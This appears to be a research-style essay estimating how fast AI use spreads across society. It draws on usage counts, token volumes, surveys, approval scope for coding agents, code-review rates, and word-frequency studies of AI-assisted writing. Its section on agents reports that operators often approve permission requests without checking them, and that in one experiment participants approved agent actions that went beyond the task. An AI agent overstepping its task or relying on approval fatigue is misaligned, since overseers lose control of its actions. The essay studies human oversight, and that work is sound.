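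If there is a maximum speed, it applies to the total rate of change across society rather than to each person's pace. The table below lists the factors behind each danger and the effect of a per-person limit.

| Danger | What drives it | Does a per-person limit touch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway system | The number of actions a system takes, or of model generations it passes through, between one human check and the next | Yes, if the system can't act without approval, each approval covers little, and the approver understands it. The group of approvers is small enough to supervise. |
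| Society-wide acceleration | The number of people using AI, the scope and effect of what they approve, and how far they move together, set against the pace at which institutions adapt | Hardly. A cut lowers the total, but growth in users or in scope can make up for it. A very tight limit could keep human workers necessary, at a high cost to those who obey it. |

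## How many people use AI and how heavily, from usage records and surveys

The speed of change across a society depends partly on how many people use AI and how much they do with it, but no public body measures either worldwide. AI companies publish figures on their own customers, and some also publish how many tokens they process. Government statisticians and economists survey samples of people and firms. Estimates of how fast AI is spreading can differ several-fold depending on which of these figures they use.

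### What the companies count as a user

OpenAI counts people as active if they have sent at least one message in the previous seven days (*How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, 2026). The 1.2 billion weekly users therefore include people who send only one message a week.

OpenAI reached a billion users by three different counts in 2026. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) reported that the ChatGPT app had a billion monthly users in May. At the end of July, the company announced a billion "active users" across all its products, including its programming model Codex, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). ChatGPT alone reached a billion weekly users in August, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*. Only the August figure continues OpenAI's series of weekly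 counts. Mistaking the May figure for a weekly one would make growth look about three months ahead of where it was.

OpenAI's rivals mostly publish monthly figures. Google had a billion monthly users for its Gemini app in August 2026, and Meta claimed more than a billion for Meta AI in autumn 2025, according to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*. A monthly count includes anyone who used the product at least once in about four weeks, so it is higher than a weekly count of the same product, but outsiders don't know by how much. Adding the figures for ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI gives 3.2 billion, or 40% of the world's people, but anyone who uses all three is counted three times. The overlap is probably large, since PYMNTS found that 83% of AI users had tried ChatGPT.

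Even one company's count of its users can be too high. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) point out in *How People Use ChatGPT* that one person may have two accounts, and that someone who uses ChatGPT on a phone and a laptop without logging in counts as two users.

Microsoft's AI diffusion reports estimate the share of each country's people who use AI products from any company. To avoid counting people once per product, Microsoft starts from the activity it can see on its own software, then adjusts for everyone else. The result depends heavily on that adjustment, especially in countries where most people go online by phone.

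### Counting messages

Message counts are a closer measure of how heavily people use AI. Chatterji and colleagues, six of whom worked at OpenAI, used the company's own message totals for consumer accounts. People sent 451 million messages a day in late June 2024 and 2,627 million a day a year later, nearly six times as many. Work messages more than tripled, while non-work messages grew eightfold. In July 2025, 700 million weekly users were sending 18 billion messages a week, an average of about 26 each, or 3.7 a day.

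The average was lower a year earlier. ChatGPT had 200 million weekly users in August 2024, according to IT之家's list, and dividing the daily messages in June 2024 by that number gives 2.3 per user. The true figure for June was probably somewhat higher, because fewer people used ChatGPT then. The average user's messages therefore rose by no more than about 60%, and most of the sixfold growth in messages came from new users.

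Chatterji and colleagues also grouped users by sign-up date. Early adopters sent more messages than later ones, but every group sent more over time. The first group used ChatGPT somewhat less during 2023 and then more from late 2024. They attribute the rise to better models and to people slowly finding new uses for them.

OpenAI's later finding that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up agrees with the earlier evidence, but it comes from a limited set of accounts. OpenAI sampled accounts opened between mid-October 2025 and 1 May 2026 and followed them to the end of May, so only those opened before December could have reached six months. It also left out people who sent nothing in the 28 days after they signed up.

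An average of 3.7 messages a day is far below the 20 approvals a day in the earlier example. If every message led to one approval, 1.2 billion users would give about 4.4 billion a day, less than a fifth of the 24 billion. A limit of 20 would then affect only the heaviest users. Use is uneven. Nearly half of adults' messages in the 2025 study came from people under 26, although the share sent by people over 35 has since risen in almost every country, according to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*.

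Many messages lead to no approval. Chatterji and colleagues used a language model to sort about 1.1 million sampled messages by what the user wanted. It labeled 49% "asking", 40% "doing" and 11% "expressing". A "doing" message requests something the user can use as is, such as a rewritten email. After an "asking" message, such as a question about how to choose a health plan, the user still has to decide and act. At that 40% share, the average user made about one and a half "doing" requests a day. Even these don't each lead to one approval, because a person may ask for five versions of a letter and send one or none.

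The labels are a model's guesses, and no researcher read the messages. The model judged each message from its text and up to ten earlier messages in the conversation, and the researchers checked its labels against people's on a public set of chats. They excluded users under 18, deleted conversations and anyone who had refused to let OpenAI train on their messages. The study also excluded accounts provided by employers and universities, so it misses much of the use in offices.

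OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the data to September 2026, but it still leaves out enterprise accounts and Codex, and OpenAI says it probably underrepresents business and technical use. It also doesn't continue the message totals. According to OpenAI's guide to the first release, the data come from a sample of 100,000 messages a month, with random noise added to protect privacy, and the tables contain only shares and rankings. Readers therefore can't tell from the tables whether people sent 3 billion or 10 billion messages a day in September 2026.

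Usage totals would have been especially useful that August. Asianet Newsable reported that OpenAI lifted the limits on ordinary text messages from free accounts that month, and totals could have helped show whether those limits had been holding down use. But free users also got a new default model in the same week, which would have made the effect of lifting the limits harder to isolate.

The share of messages that concern paid work depends on whose messages the researchers look at. In June 2025 it was about 27% for ChatGPT worldwide. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a different paper with the same title, covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and its figure for India is 18.5%, from a sample that was younger and had more students. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found 61.1% in 37,845 Australian conversations, compared with 37.3% in OpenAI's worldwide Signals data. The Australian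 chats come from WildChat, a public collection from people who used a third-party chatbot and agreed to share what they wrote, and these volunteers are not a representative sample of Australians. The gap between 27% and 37.3% may not show a rise in work use, because the two worldwide figures may cover different months.

Usage differs as much between products as between samples. Computer programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, but a 2025 study by Handa and colleagues at Anthropic found that it made up 33% of work-related conversations with Claude. The study is part of the company's Economic Index, which sorts Claude conversations by the job tasks they resemble. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the kinds of people who use each product, and add that Anthropic's researchers kept only conversations that might involve a job. Although the Index is good evidence of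 what Claude's users do at work, it is poor evidence of what people in general do with AI.

### Why tokens overstate use

Token counts cover everything a company's models process, whether a person or a program requested it. The best-known figures are from Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), reported in *I/O 2026* that its monthly total rose from 9.7 trillion tokens in May 2024 to about 480 trillion in May 2025 and more than 3,200 trillion in May 2026. The total grew nearly fiftyfold in the first year and nearly sevenfold in the second.

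People cannot have read most of this text. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through 160,000 tokens in eight hours. At that pace, reading Google's monthly volume would take about 670 million people eight hours every day.

Reasoning accounts for part of the excess. Newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these count as tokens even if the user never sees them. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* cites an analysis in which one Gemini model used about 17 times as many tokens per request as the version before it. If everyone switched from the old model to the new one and asked the same questions, the token count would rise about 17-fold. Google's total more than doubled between May and June 2025, to 980 trillion, and no count of users rose nearly that fast.

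Long inputs raise token counts further. A language model has no memory between turns, so the software normally sends it the whole conversation again with every new question. In a chat of ten questions at 100 tokens each, with answers of 400 tokens, the person and the model together write 5,000 tokens. The model processes 27,500, because it processes the first exchange ten times, the second nine times and so on. Agents can process far more, since they may take hundreds of steps and resend long files at each one. Companies can store and reuse some of this work, but Google doesn't say how it counts the reused part.

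Google also places AI-written summaries above many of its search results. Pichai said these "AI Overviews" had 2.5 billion monthly users, more than twice the number who use ChatGPT in a week. Someone who searches for a train time may scroll past the summary without having asked for it or approved anything, but its tokens are still counted.

Another part of the total comes from other companies' software, which sends requests to Google's models through an API. This traffic grew from 10 billion tokens a minute in the last quarter of 2025 to more than 16 billion by late April 2026, according to Pichai (2026), in *Q1 2026 earnings call*. Pichai put it at roughly 19 billion a minute in May 2026, or about 820 trillion a month, a quarter of everything Google processed. Some of these tokens are used to answer shoppers' questions on websites, and others are used by programs that run overnight unattended.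 OpenAI reported 6 billion tokens a minute for its API alone in October 2025, according to Mediafax's *Sam Altman, directorul OpenAI, susține că ChatGPT a atins 800 de milioane*.

OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests on to many companies' models, has published a study of about 100 trillion tokens of usage across those models. That is roughly what Google processed in a single day in May 2026. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, so the study provides little evidence of how a billion ordinary users use AI.

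Token counts are still useful because they include activity that user counts miss. An agent that works all night for one person adds no users but may add millions of tokens, which also use up scarce chip capacity.

### Asking people and firms

A survey can count each person once, however many AI products they use, and can include people who use none. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a sample of American firms whether they use AI. About 18% said yes in November 2025 and about 22% in July 2026. Both figures come from after the Bureau changed its question, so they can't be compared with earlier ones. Depending on the wording, the same firm could give different answers. If its only AI is the bookkeeper's chatbot, it might truthfully say no if asked about making its products and yes if asked about the business as a whole.

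The share of firms using AI is also a rough measure of how much AI they use. A bakery with four staff counts as much as a bank with 40,000, and a firm that answers yes can have one employee trying AI or rely on AI agents for much of its work. Use among the 22% could grow tenfold without changing the figure.

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey individuals instead. (Deming was also the only author of the 2025 ChatGPT study who didn't work at OpenAI.) They found that 28% of US adults used ChatGPT in late 2024, a figure Chatterji and colleagues cite. This is an adoption rate, like the Census Bureau's. They have also estimated the share of all working hours that people spend using AI, which reflects how much each person uses it. If 40 of a firm's 100 employees use AI for two hours of a 40-hour week, adoption is 40% but AI's share of working hours is only 2%. If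 the same 40 people start using it for four hours a week, adoption stays at 40% and AI's share of hours doubles to 4%.

Surveys rely on people remembering and reporting what they did. Chatterji and colleagues expect bias in such answers. Some employees may hide their use from an employer, and others may not realise that a feature in their email program is AI. The hours people report also become a worse measure of AI use as agents spread. Someone who takes 10 minutes to give an agent a job and 10 more to check the result will report 20 minutes, even if the agent worked for eight hours in between.

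Both surveys cover only the United States. OpenAI reports that over half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in a language other than English, and that its user numbers have grown fastest in Africa and Asia.

### Sevenfold growth in tokens, less than twofold in users

Google's token volume grew nearly sevenfold between May 2025 and May 2026. ChatGPT's weekly users grew 1.8-fold between the end of March 2025 and the end of March 2026. Dividing the growth in tokens by the growth in users suggests that tokens per user rose 3.7-fold.

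Google's tokens don't come from ChatGPT's users, so the comparison is consistent with a large rise in use per person but doesn't establish one. Google's volume could have risen because it put summaries on more search pages, won developers from a competitor or switched to models that reason at greater length. Any of these could happen while each person kept using AI exactly as before.

Figures from a single company are better evidence. Pichai reported that the Gemini app had 400 million monthly users in May 2025 and more than 900 million a year later, and that daily requests grew more than sevenfold over the same period. Requests per user therefore roughly tripled. But Google chose which numbers to announce and doesn't define a request, so the count might include requests that the software sends on a schedule.

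| Measure | Start | End | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, all Google products | about 480 trillion a month, May 2025 | over 3.2 quadrillion a month, May 2026 | nearly 7 times |
| Gemini app, users | 400 million a month, May 2025 | over 900 million a month, May 2026 | over 2 times |
| Gemini app, requests | no total published, May 2025 | no total published, May 2026 | over 7 times |
| ChatGPT, users | 500 million a week, March 2025 | over 900 million a week, March 2026 | 1.8 times |
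| ChatGPT, messages on consumer plans | 451 million a day, June 2024 | 2,627 million a day, June 2025 | 5.8 times |

The most extreme case is Google's staff. Their AI programming tools processed half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 and more than three trillion a day by mid-May, according to Pichai. More employees may have started using the tools, but much of the rise probably came from agents doing more for each person.

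These figures give some support for a per-person limit. In the Gemini app, heavier use contributed more to the growth in requests than new users did, and a per-person limit would restrict heavier use. To have much effect, the limit would have to be close to people's current use, at a few requests a day rather than 20.

All of this assumes that approvals rise and fall with messages or requests, and nobody has measured whether they do. For example, a housing officer might ask a chatbot to draft a letter refusing to repair a tenant's ceiling. The provider would record a message and a few hundred tokens, and if surveyed, she might report five minutes of use. Neither the records nor the survey would show whether she sent the letter, how carefully she read it, or whether the ceiling later collapsed.

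Counting approvals would require observing what people do after the answer appears, and most of that happens in email programs, on paper and in conversation, where AI companies can't see it. Agents are a partial exception, because when an agent has to ask before making a payment or deleting a file, its software can record the request, the person's reply and every action that followed.

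## How much work one approval covers when people use AI agents

Most published records of how much work one approval covers come from programming. A tool call is one use of a tool by an agent. If the operator approves every tool call, the scope of an approval, *s*, is 1. If she lets the agent work until it finishes a job, one approval covers every call it makes, and *s* can reach the hundreds.

### How long agents run between human inputs

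Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the most detailed public figures. Its researchers analysed millions of interactions from two sources. They could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In traffic from other companies' software, they could see individual tool calls but couldn't link them into sessions.

In Claude Code, a "turn" runs from the moment the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the longest turns got longer. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes, and by early January 2026, one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. That duration then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and the new users gave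 the agent smaller jobs.

Turn length measures time, so it is only a rough guide to *s*. A faster model does more in 45 seconds, and an operator may approve several commands within one turn.

The figures on automatic approval are closer to what the formula needs. At the time, Claude Code by default asked users to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from approving each step to watching and stepping in, rather than giving up oversight. In Scharre's terms, they move from "in the loop" to "on the loop."

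Experience may be only part of the explanation. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study averaged about five a day. People who used the agent that heavily may have trusted it more from the start. They may also have given it harder tasks, which need more correction.

In the traffic from other companies, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Claude classified the calls and sometimes detected a person where there was none, so both figures are upper bounds. The gap suggests that each approval covers the most work on the most complex tasks. But only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If a rise in *s* consists mostly of file edits that anyone can undo, the average effect of an action,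 *e*, stays small.

### What repeated requests do to the people who answer them

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they handle an agent's requests for permission. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly half of the 107 said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time.

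The interviewees blamed deadlines, familiarity and the number of requests. One complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to a later study by Anthropic. Taken literally, a request every 10 seconds over those 20 hours would mean 7,200 requests a week.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or hurry rather than a settled preference. Software should therefore not treat fifty clicks on "allow" as a sign that the person wants the fifty-first approval to be automatic. A standing permission can make *s* jump, because one click then covers every later action of the same kind, and a tired person may grant that permission just to stop the questions.

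Three-quarters of the respondents said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain wider privileges, and 62% said they would never grant access to sensitive data. The respondents were volunteers recruited through professional contacts and social media, and their answers are self-reports rather than observations of their behavior.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the percentage alone doesn't show carelessness. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers replaced the text of one request, partway through a coding session, with a clearly dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid professional testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

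The testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, because it was explaining why new sessions on most individual and team plans would stop asking for approval of each action from 14 August. An automated check now allows or blocks each action instead, and it blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. If those figures hold up in ordinary work, the change makes the agent safer. It also means that people no longer set the pace of individual actions, since one instruction now covers everything the agent does until it stops or asks.

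The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work. A plan covers far more than one command, so people gave more thought to approvals with wider scope. Part of the difference may be that a plan prompts people to consider how the job should be done, rather than just whether to allow a command.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) blame design. They argue that long use of automation wears down the skills an overseer needs. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this effect in 1983 as an irony of automation, because a better machine gives people less practice and leaves them less ready when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend deliberate pauses at important points, training in the signs of fatigue, and rotation of overseers. All of these would slow people down, which would strengthen the safety case for approval,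 but someone would have to pay for the extra time.

### Twenty approvals a day, with one action each or fifty

Suppose a company has 200 operators, and a rule limits each of them to 20 approvals a day. They all reach the limit and spend two minutes on each approval. At first each approval allows one action. Later the company buys better agents, and each approval allows 50.

| | One action per approval | Fifty actions per approval |
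|---|---|---|
| Approvals per operator per day | 20 | 20 |
| Actions across the company per day | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Operator's time per action | 2 minutes | 2.4 seconds |
| Faulty actions proposed per day, at 1 in 100 | 40 | 2,000 |
| Approvals that include a faulty action | 1 in 100 | about 2 in 5 |

Everyone still follows the rule and works at the same pace, but the company's agents do 50 times as much. To bring the total back to 4,000, the company would have to cut each operator's allowance from 20 approvals a day to two a week.

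World population caps the number of operators, but nothing in human biology stops *s* from rising 50-fold.

The average number of actions per approval can also rise while the typical approval stays the same. If 99 approvals cover one action each and the hundredth covers 5,000, the average is about 51. Claude Code's records would fit this pattern, because the median turn stayed steady while the longest turns got longer, but they don't show how many actions each approval covered.

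Fifty actions don't always have 50 times the effect of one. An agent that splits one large edit into 50 small ones raises *s* and lowers *e*, but the total effect stays the same. The example assumes that the later actions are as large as the earlier ones.

### Review at a company that doubled its output

Programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a bundle of proposed changes that a colleague can check before it is merged into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

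The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not account for all of the rise. He et al. compared each developer with coworkers in the same month and cautiously estimated that AI multiplied pull requests by 1.46. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so a typical approval covered more code.

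The company's total volume rose 3.1-fold, but the number of human reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% to 84%.

Those shares imply that for every 100 pull requests at the start, a person commented on 39, and 11 got no human review. By the end, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 at the start. People commented on about 65 of them, and about 99 got no human review. The number with comments therefore grew by about two-thirds, roughly as fast as the number of reviewers, while the number with no human review grew ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

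This is good evidence that careful review moves at a human pace. It also shows how output can grow faster than that pace. During 2025, work piled up waiting for reviewers, until one pull request in ten took more than about 66 hours from start to finish. The delays then shortened, but only because the company sent less work through careful review. Among the pull requests that still got a comment, the slowest tenth took more than about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the rise.

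The extra speed did not visibly reduce code quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written work with a fix than with a new feature. The researchers warn that these measures miss defects that build up slowly. The company also offered unusually good conditions for using AI, with no cap on what developers could spend on the tools.

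*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, mostly AI developers. Throughout the period, a person other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted pull requests, but this gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among people who run fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. These people already worked with less review than others before such tools were in use.

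*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects have no recorded review. Maintainers may look at a change without leaving a comment, so the share without oversight is probably lower. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI had no outside review or comment.

### One engineer and half a million lines

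*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used a team of AI agents to move Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, four groups of 16 agents rewrote 535,496 lines in about two days. Two automated reviews checked each batch of changes. The new code didn't compile into a working program at first, and the agents spent about 12 more hours fixing some 1,600 errors.

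Reading that much code at one line every two seconds, eight hours a day, would take 37 days. Sumner, who directed the work, therefore can't have approved it line by line while it was being written. He decided how to divide the job, what the agents should check and when to restart them, and each decision covered thousands of lines.

This is a single, atypical case. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used a model that the company had not yet released. The agents also had the old program to copy, so they didn't have to decide what the new one should do. In a note posted the same day, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) called the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering". The project shows how large *s* can become for an expert with great resources, but it isn't evidence of the average.

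### Rubber stamps and less careful rivals

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that requiring a person to approve every action usually fails because it removes most of the benefit of automation. Either the person starts approving actions without checking them, or customers choose a less safe product. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this requirement an extreme form of oversight and prefer controls such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-outs and limits on what a system may access.

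There is strong evidence that people approve requests with little scrutiny when the requests are frequent and small. Besides Anthropic's test, Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Participants explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's task. Rules they wrote in advance stopped even fewer of these actions, so broader approvals aren't necessarily better.

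The claim about rivals has less support. Among business customers that adopted Claude Code's automatic approval, those who use it ship about 25% more pull requests, but they chose the setting themselves and may have been more productive anyway. None of these studies tracks a careful company losing its market to a careless one. Narayanan and Kapoor give an example that points the other way: the cautious Waymo leads in self-driving cars, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Most uses of AI agents, though, need no licence that regulators could take away. Narayanan and Kapoor still expect companies to keep control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable.

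Review still holds back some output. Developers reject two plans in five, and the reviewers at He's company kept commenting at their old rate while their queue grew. People seem to ration their attention and focus it where they expect trouble.

The total rate of change also depends on what happens to work that nobody reviews. If He's company had limited each reviewer's approvals, the limit would have reduced approvals without comment, the kind that had doubled. The 99 in every 310 pull requests that no person reviewed would still have gone through, unless the rule also said that nothing may take effect without a reviewer.

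## How fast AI-assisted writing spread, from the analysis of texts

Outside programming, hardly anyone logs what people do with an AI's output, but a lot of it ends up in public writing, such as bank customers' complaints and scientific papers. Someone has already approved these texts by the time they are filed or published, so the share written with a language model's help is a measure of how much AI-assisted work has taken effect. One text seldom gives enough evidence to tell whether a model helped write it, but researchers can estimate the share across thousands of texts because language models favour certain words.

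### Fitting a mixture of human and model writing

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, studied peer reviews, the reports in which researchers judge one another's papers before publication. In reviews for ICLR 2024, a large AI conference, "commendable" was 9.8 times as likely to appear in a sentence as before, and "meticulous" was 34.7 times as likely. Their method uses such shifts to estimate how much of a collection of texts came from an AI model, without deciding who wrote any particular sentence.

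1. They take older reviews that people are known to have written.
2. They give a language model the papers and the reviewing instructions, and have it write reviews of its own.
3. They count how often each adjective turns up in the human sentences and in the model's.
4. They treat the new collection as a mixture, with a share α of sentences from the model and 1 − α from people, and look for the α that makes the actual sentences most probable.

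The last step is simple arithmetic when only one word is used. Suppose "commendable" appears in 1% of human sentences, 21% of the model's and 3% of those in the new collection. The new figure is a tenth of the way from the human figure to the model's, so α, the estimated share of AI-written sentences, is 10%. An estimate from one word would be unreliable, so Liang and colleagues use all the adjectives together. They also test the method on collections of human and AI text they mixed themselves in known proportions.

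"Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale" estimated that a model had written or substantially changed 10.6% of the sentences in reviews for ICLR 2024 and 16.9% in reviews for EMNLP 2023, a conference on language processing. The share jumped in the last three days before a deadline. Reviews for the *Nature* family of journals showed no significant change.

Step 2 is the weak point, because nobody knows which models the real reviewers used or what they asked for. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) notes that two teams fitted mixtures to the same kind of text, computer-science abstracts from early 2024, and got estimates of 35% and 18%.

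### Counting excess words

The second method needs no model-written text. *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2024) adapted it from studies of excess mortality, which compare deaths in a pandemic with the number predicted from earlier years. The paper used 14.4 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. It extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to 2024 and compared the result with the word's actual frequency. "Delves" was 28 times as common as expected. Almost all the excess words in 2024 were matters of style, whereas those during the Covid pandemic had been about the subject, such as "respiratory".

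Holzwarth and colleagues use the word "these" as an example. On its earlier trend, it would have appeared in 33% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, but it appeared in 50%. The extra 17 percentage points are a first estimate of the share of abstracts edited with AI, but this is too low because models also edit abstracts that would have contained "these" anyway. If every AI-edited abstract contains the word, editing can add it only to the 67% that would otherwise have lacked it, so the edited share is 17/67, or about 25%. In 100 abstracts, the 25 edited ones would all contain "these", as would a third of the other 75, for a total of 50.

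Models don't put "these" in every abstract, so 25% is still a minimum. If it appeared in only two-thirds of the edited abstracts, about half of all abstracts would have to be edited to produce the same 50%. In general, the share is

(observed frequency − expected human frequency) / (frequency in AI-edited text − expected human frequency)

This is the same equation as in the "commendable" example. The mixture method estimates how often words appear in AI-edited text by having a model write some, while Holzwarth and colleagues assume the maximum, 100%. To make that assumption nearly true, they search for a large set of words, so that nearly every edited text should contain at least one. In a simulation where the true share was known, the estimate was within 2 percentage points of it.

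The refinement makes a large difference to the older estimates. Kobak and colleagues had estimated that at least 10% of abstracts in 2024 were processed with a language model. Holzwarth's estimate for the same year is 31%, though it comes from a narrower set of open-access papers.

### The first two years

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) then applied the mixture method outside science in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*. The paper analysed 687,241 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 537,413 company press releases, 304.3 million LinkedIn job adverts and 15,919 press releases from United Nations country teams, covering January 2022 to September 2024.

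The share of AI-modified text in the complaints began to climb three to four months after ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. It rose from a false-alarm level of 1.5% to 15.3% by August 2023, but was only 17.7% a year later. In press releases on Newswire, one of three distribution services in the study, the share reached 24.3% in December 2023 and was 23.8% the following September. In the UN teams' releases, it rose from 3.1% in the first quarter of 2023 to 10.1% in the third, then more slowly to 13.7% a year later.

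Job adverts began to change after about five months. The AI-assisted share was 3–4% across all firms, since large employers post most adverts and can reuse old ones. Among small firms it peaked at 6–10% in July 2023, depending on the occupation, and some groups of young small firms reached 15%. The data end in October 2023.

The shift was visible within half a year and had mostly leveled off within about a year. Liang and colleagues suggest that everyone who wanted the help may already have had it, or that newer models and more careful users may have become harder to detect. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations, and the figures are now dated.

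### Where things stood in 2026

AI use in biomedical papers kept rising through 2025. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that, among 1.2 million open-access papers, 19% showed signs of AI help somewhere in the main text in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025. In December 2025, the share was 89% for the main text and 68% for abstracts alone. Surveys make the high figures more plausible. In one by the publisher Wiley in mid-2025, more than 70% of respondents said they used AI for help with writing.

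AI-assisted writing was still spreading across the web in 2026, and faster than before. Studies of the web use detectors, programs that judge each document separately. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran two detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected for each one's errors. They estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. The share was about 33% for pages only in English and about 6% on US government and university domains.

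*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, used the same archive and one of the same detectors but found signs of AI in only 10% of English pages in July 2026. It did not correct for AI text that the detector missed. If the detector caught 72% of AI text, as it did in Visokay's tests on English, the correction would raise 10% only to about 14%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the choice of pages and the detector's confidence threshold. The share of AI text is therefore uncertain by a factor of two or three, but it is clearly rising. Pew's share for .com pages also rose faster from early 2025 to early 2026 (5.5% to 9.4%) than in the year before (3.8% to 5.5%).

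Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* puts the share of new English articles that are mainly AI-generated at 36% a year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years. The share then stayed near 50% from early 2025 to early 2026. Graphite, a marketing agency, suggests that publishers stopped there because such articles do badly in search results. If so, the share was limited by demand, not by how fast people can approve articles. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which counts all kinds of pages, estimates that 35% of newly published English websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025.

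Even after people's habits settle and the share of new pages written by AI levels off, the share of all pages written by AI can keep rising for years, because old pages stay online. For example, if a collection of 1,000 human-written pages gains 100 pages a year, half of them written by AI, it is 4.5% AI-written after one year and 17% after five.

| Text | First clear rise | Latest measurement | Levelled off? |
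|---|---|---|---|
| US consumer complaints | 3–4 months after ChatGPT's release | 17.7% of text, August 2024 | Nearly, from August 2023 |
| Press releases on Newswire | 3–4 months | 23.8% of text, September 2024 | Yes, from December 2023 |
| Biomedical papers | Early 2023 | 89% of papers, December 2025 | No |
| New English articles online | Within a year | 50% of articles, early 2026 | Yes, from early 2025 |
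| All crawled web pages | 2023 | 24% of pages, August 2026 | No, the rise sped up |

The percentages aren't directly comparable because the 89% is a share of papers, including any in which a model helped with only one paragraph, while the 17.7% for complaints is a share of the text.

AI-assisted writing spread later in some kinds of text. In *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026), which covers Japanese research grants, a detector flagged almost no project abstracts from fiscal 2022 for possible AI use. The share rose clearly only in fiscal 2025, and in fiscal 2026 the detector flagged 2,321 of 12,101 abstracts, or 19.2%. About 9% of American newspaper articles contained AI text in the summer of 2025, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), which covers 186,000 articles. The share was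 higher at small local papers. Opinion pieces in three national newspapers were 6.4 times as likely to contain AI text as news articles in the same papers.

### One person, one complaint

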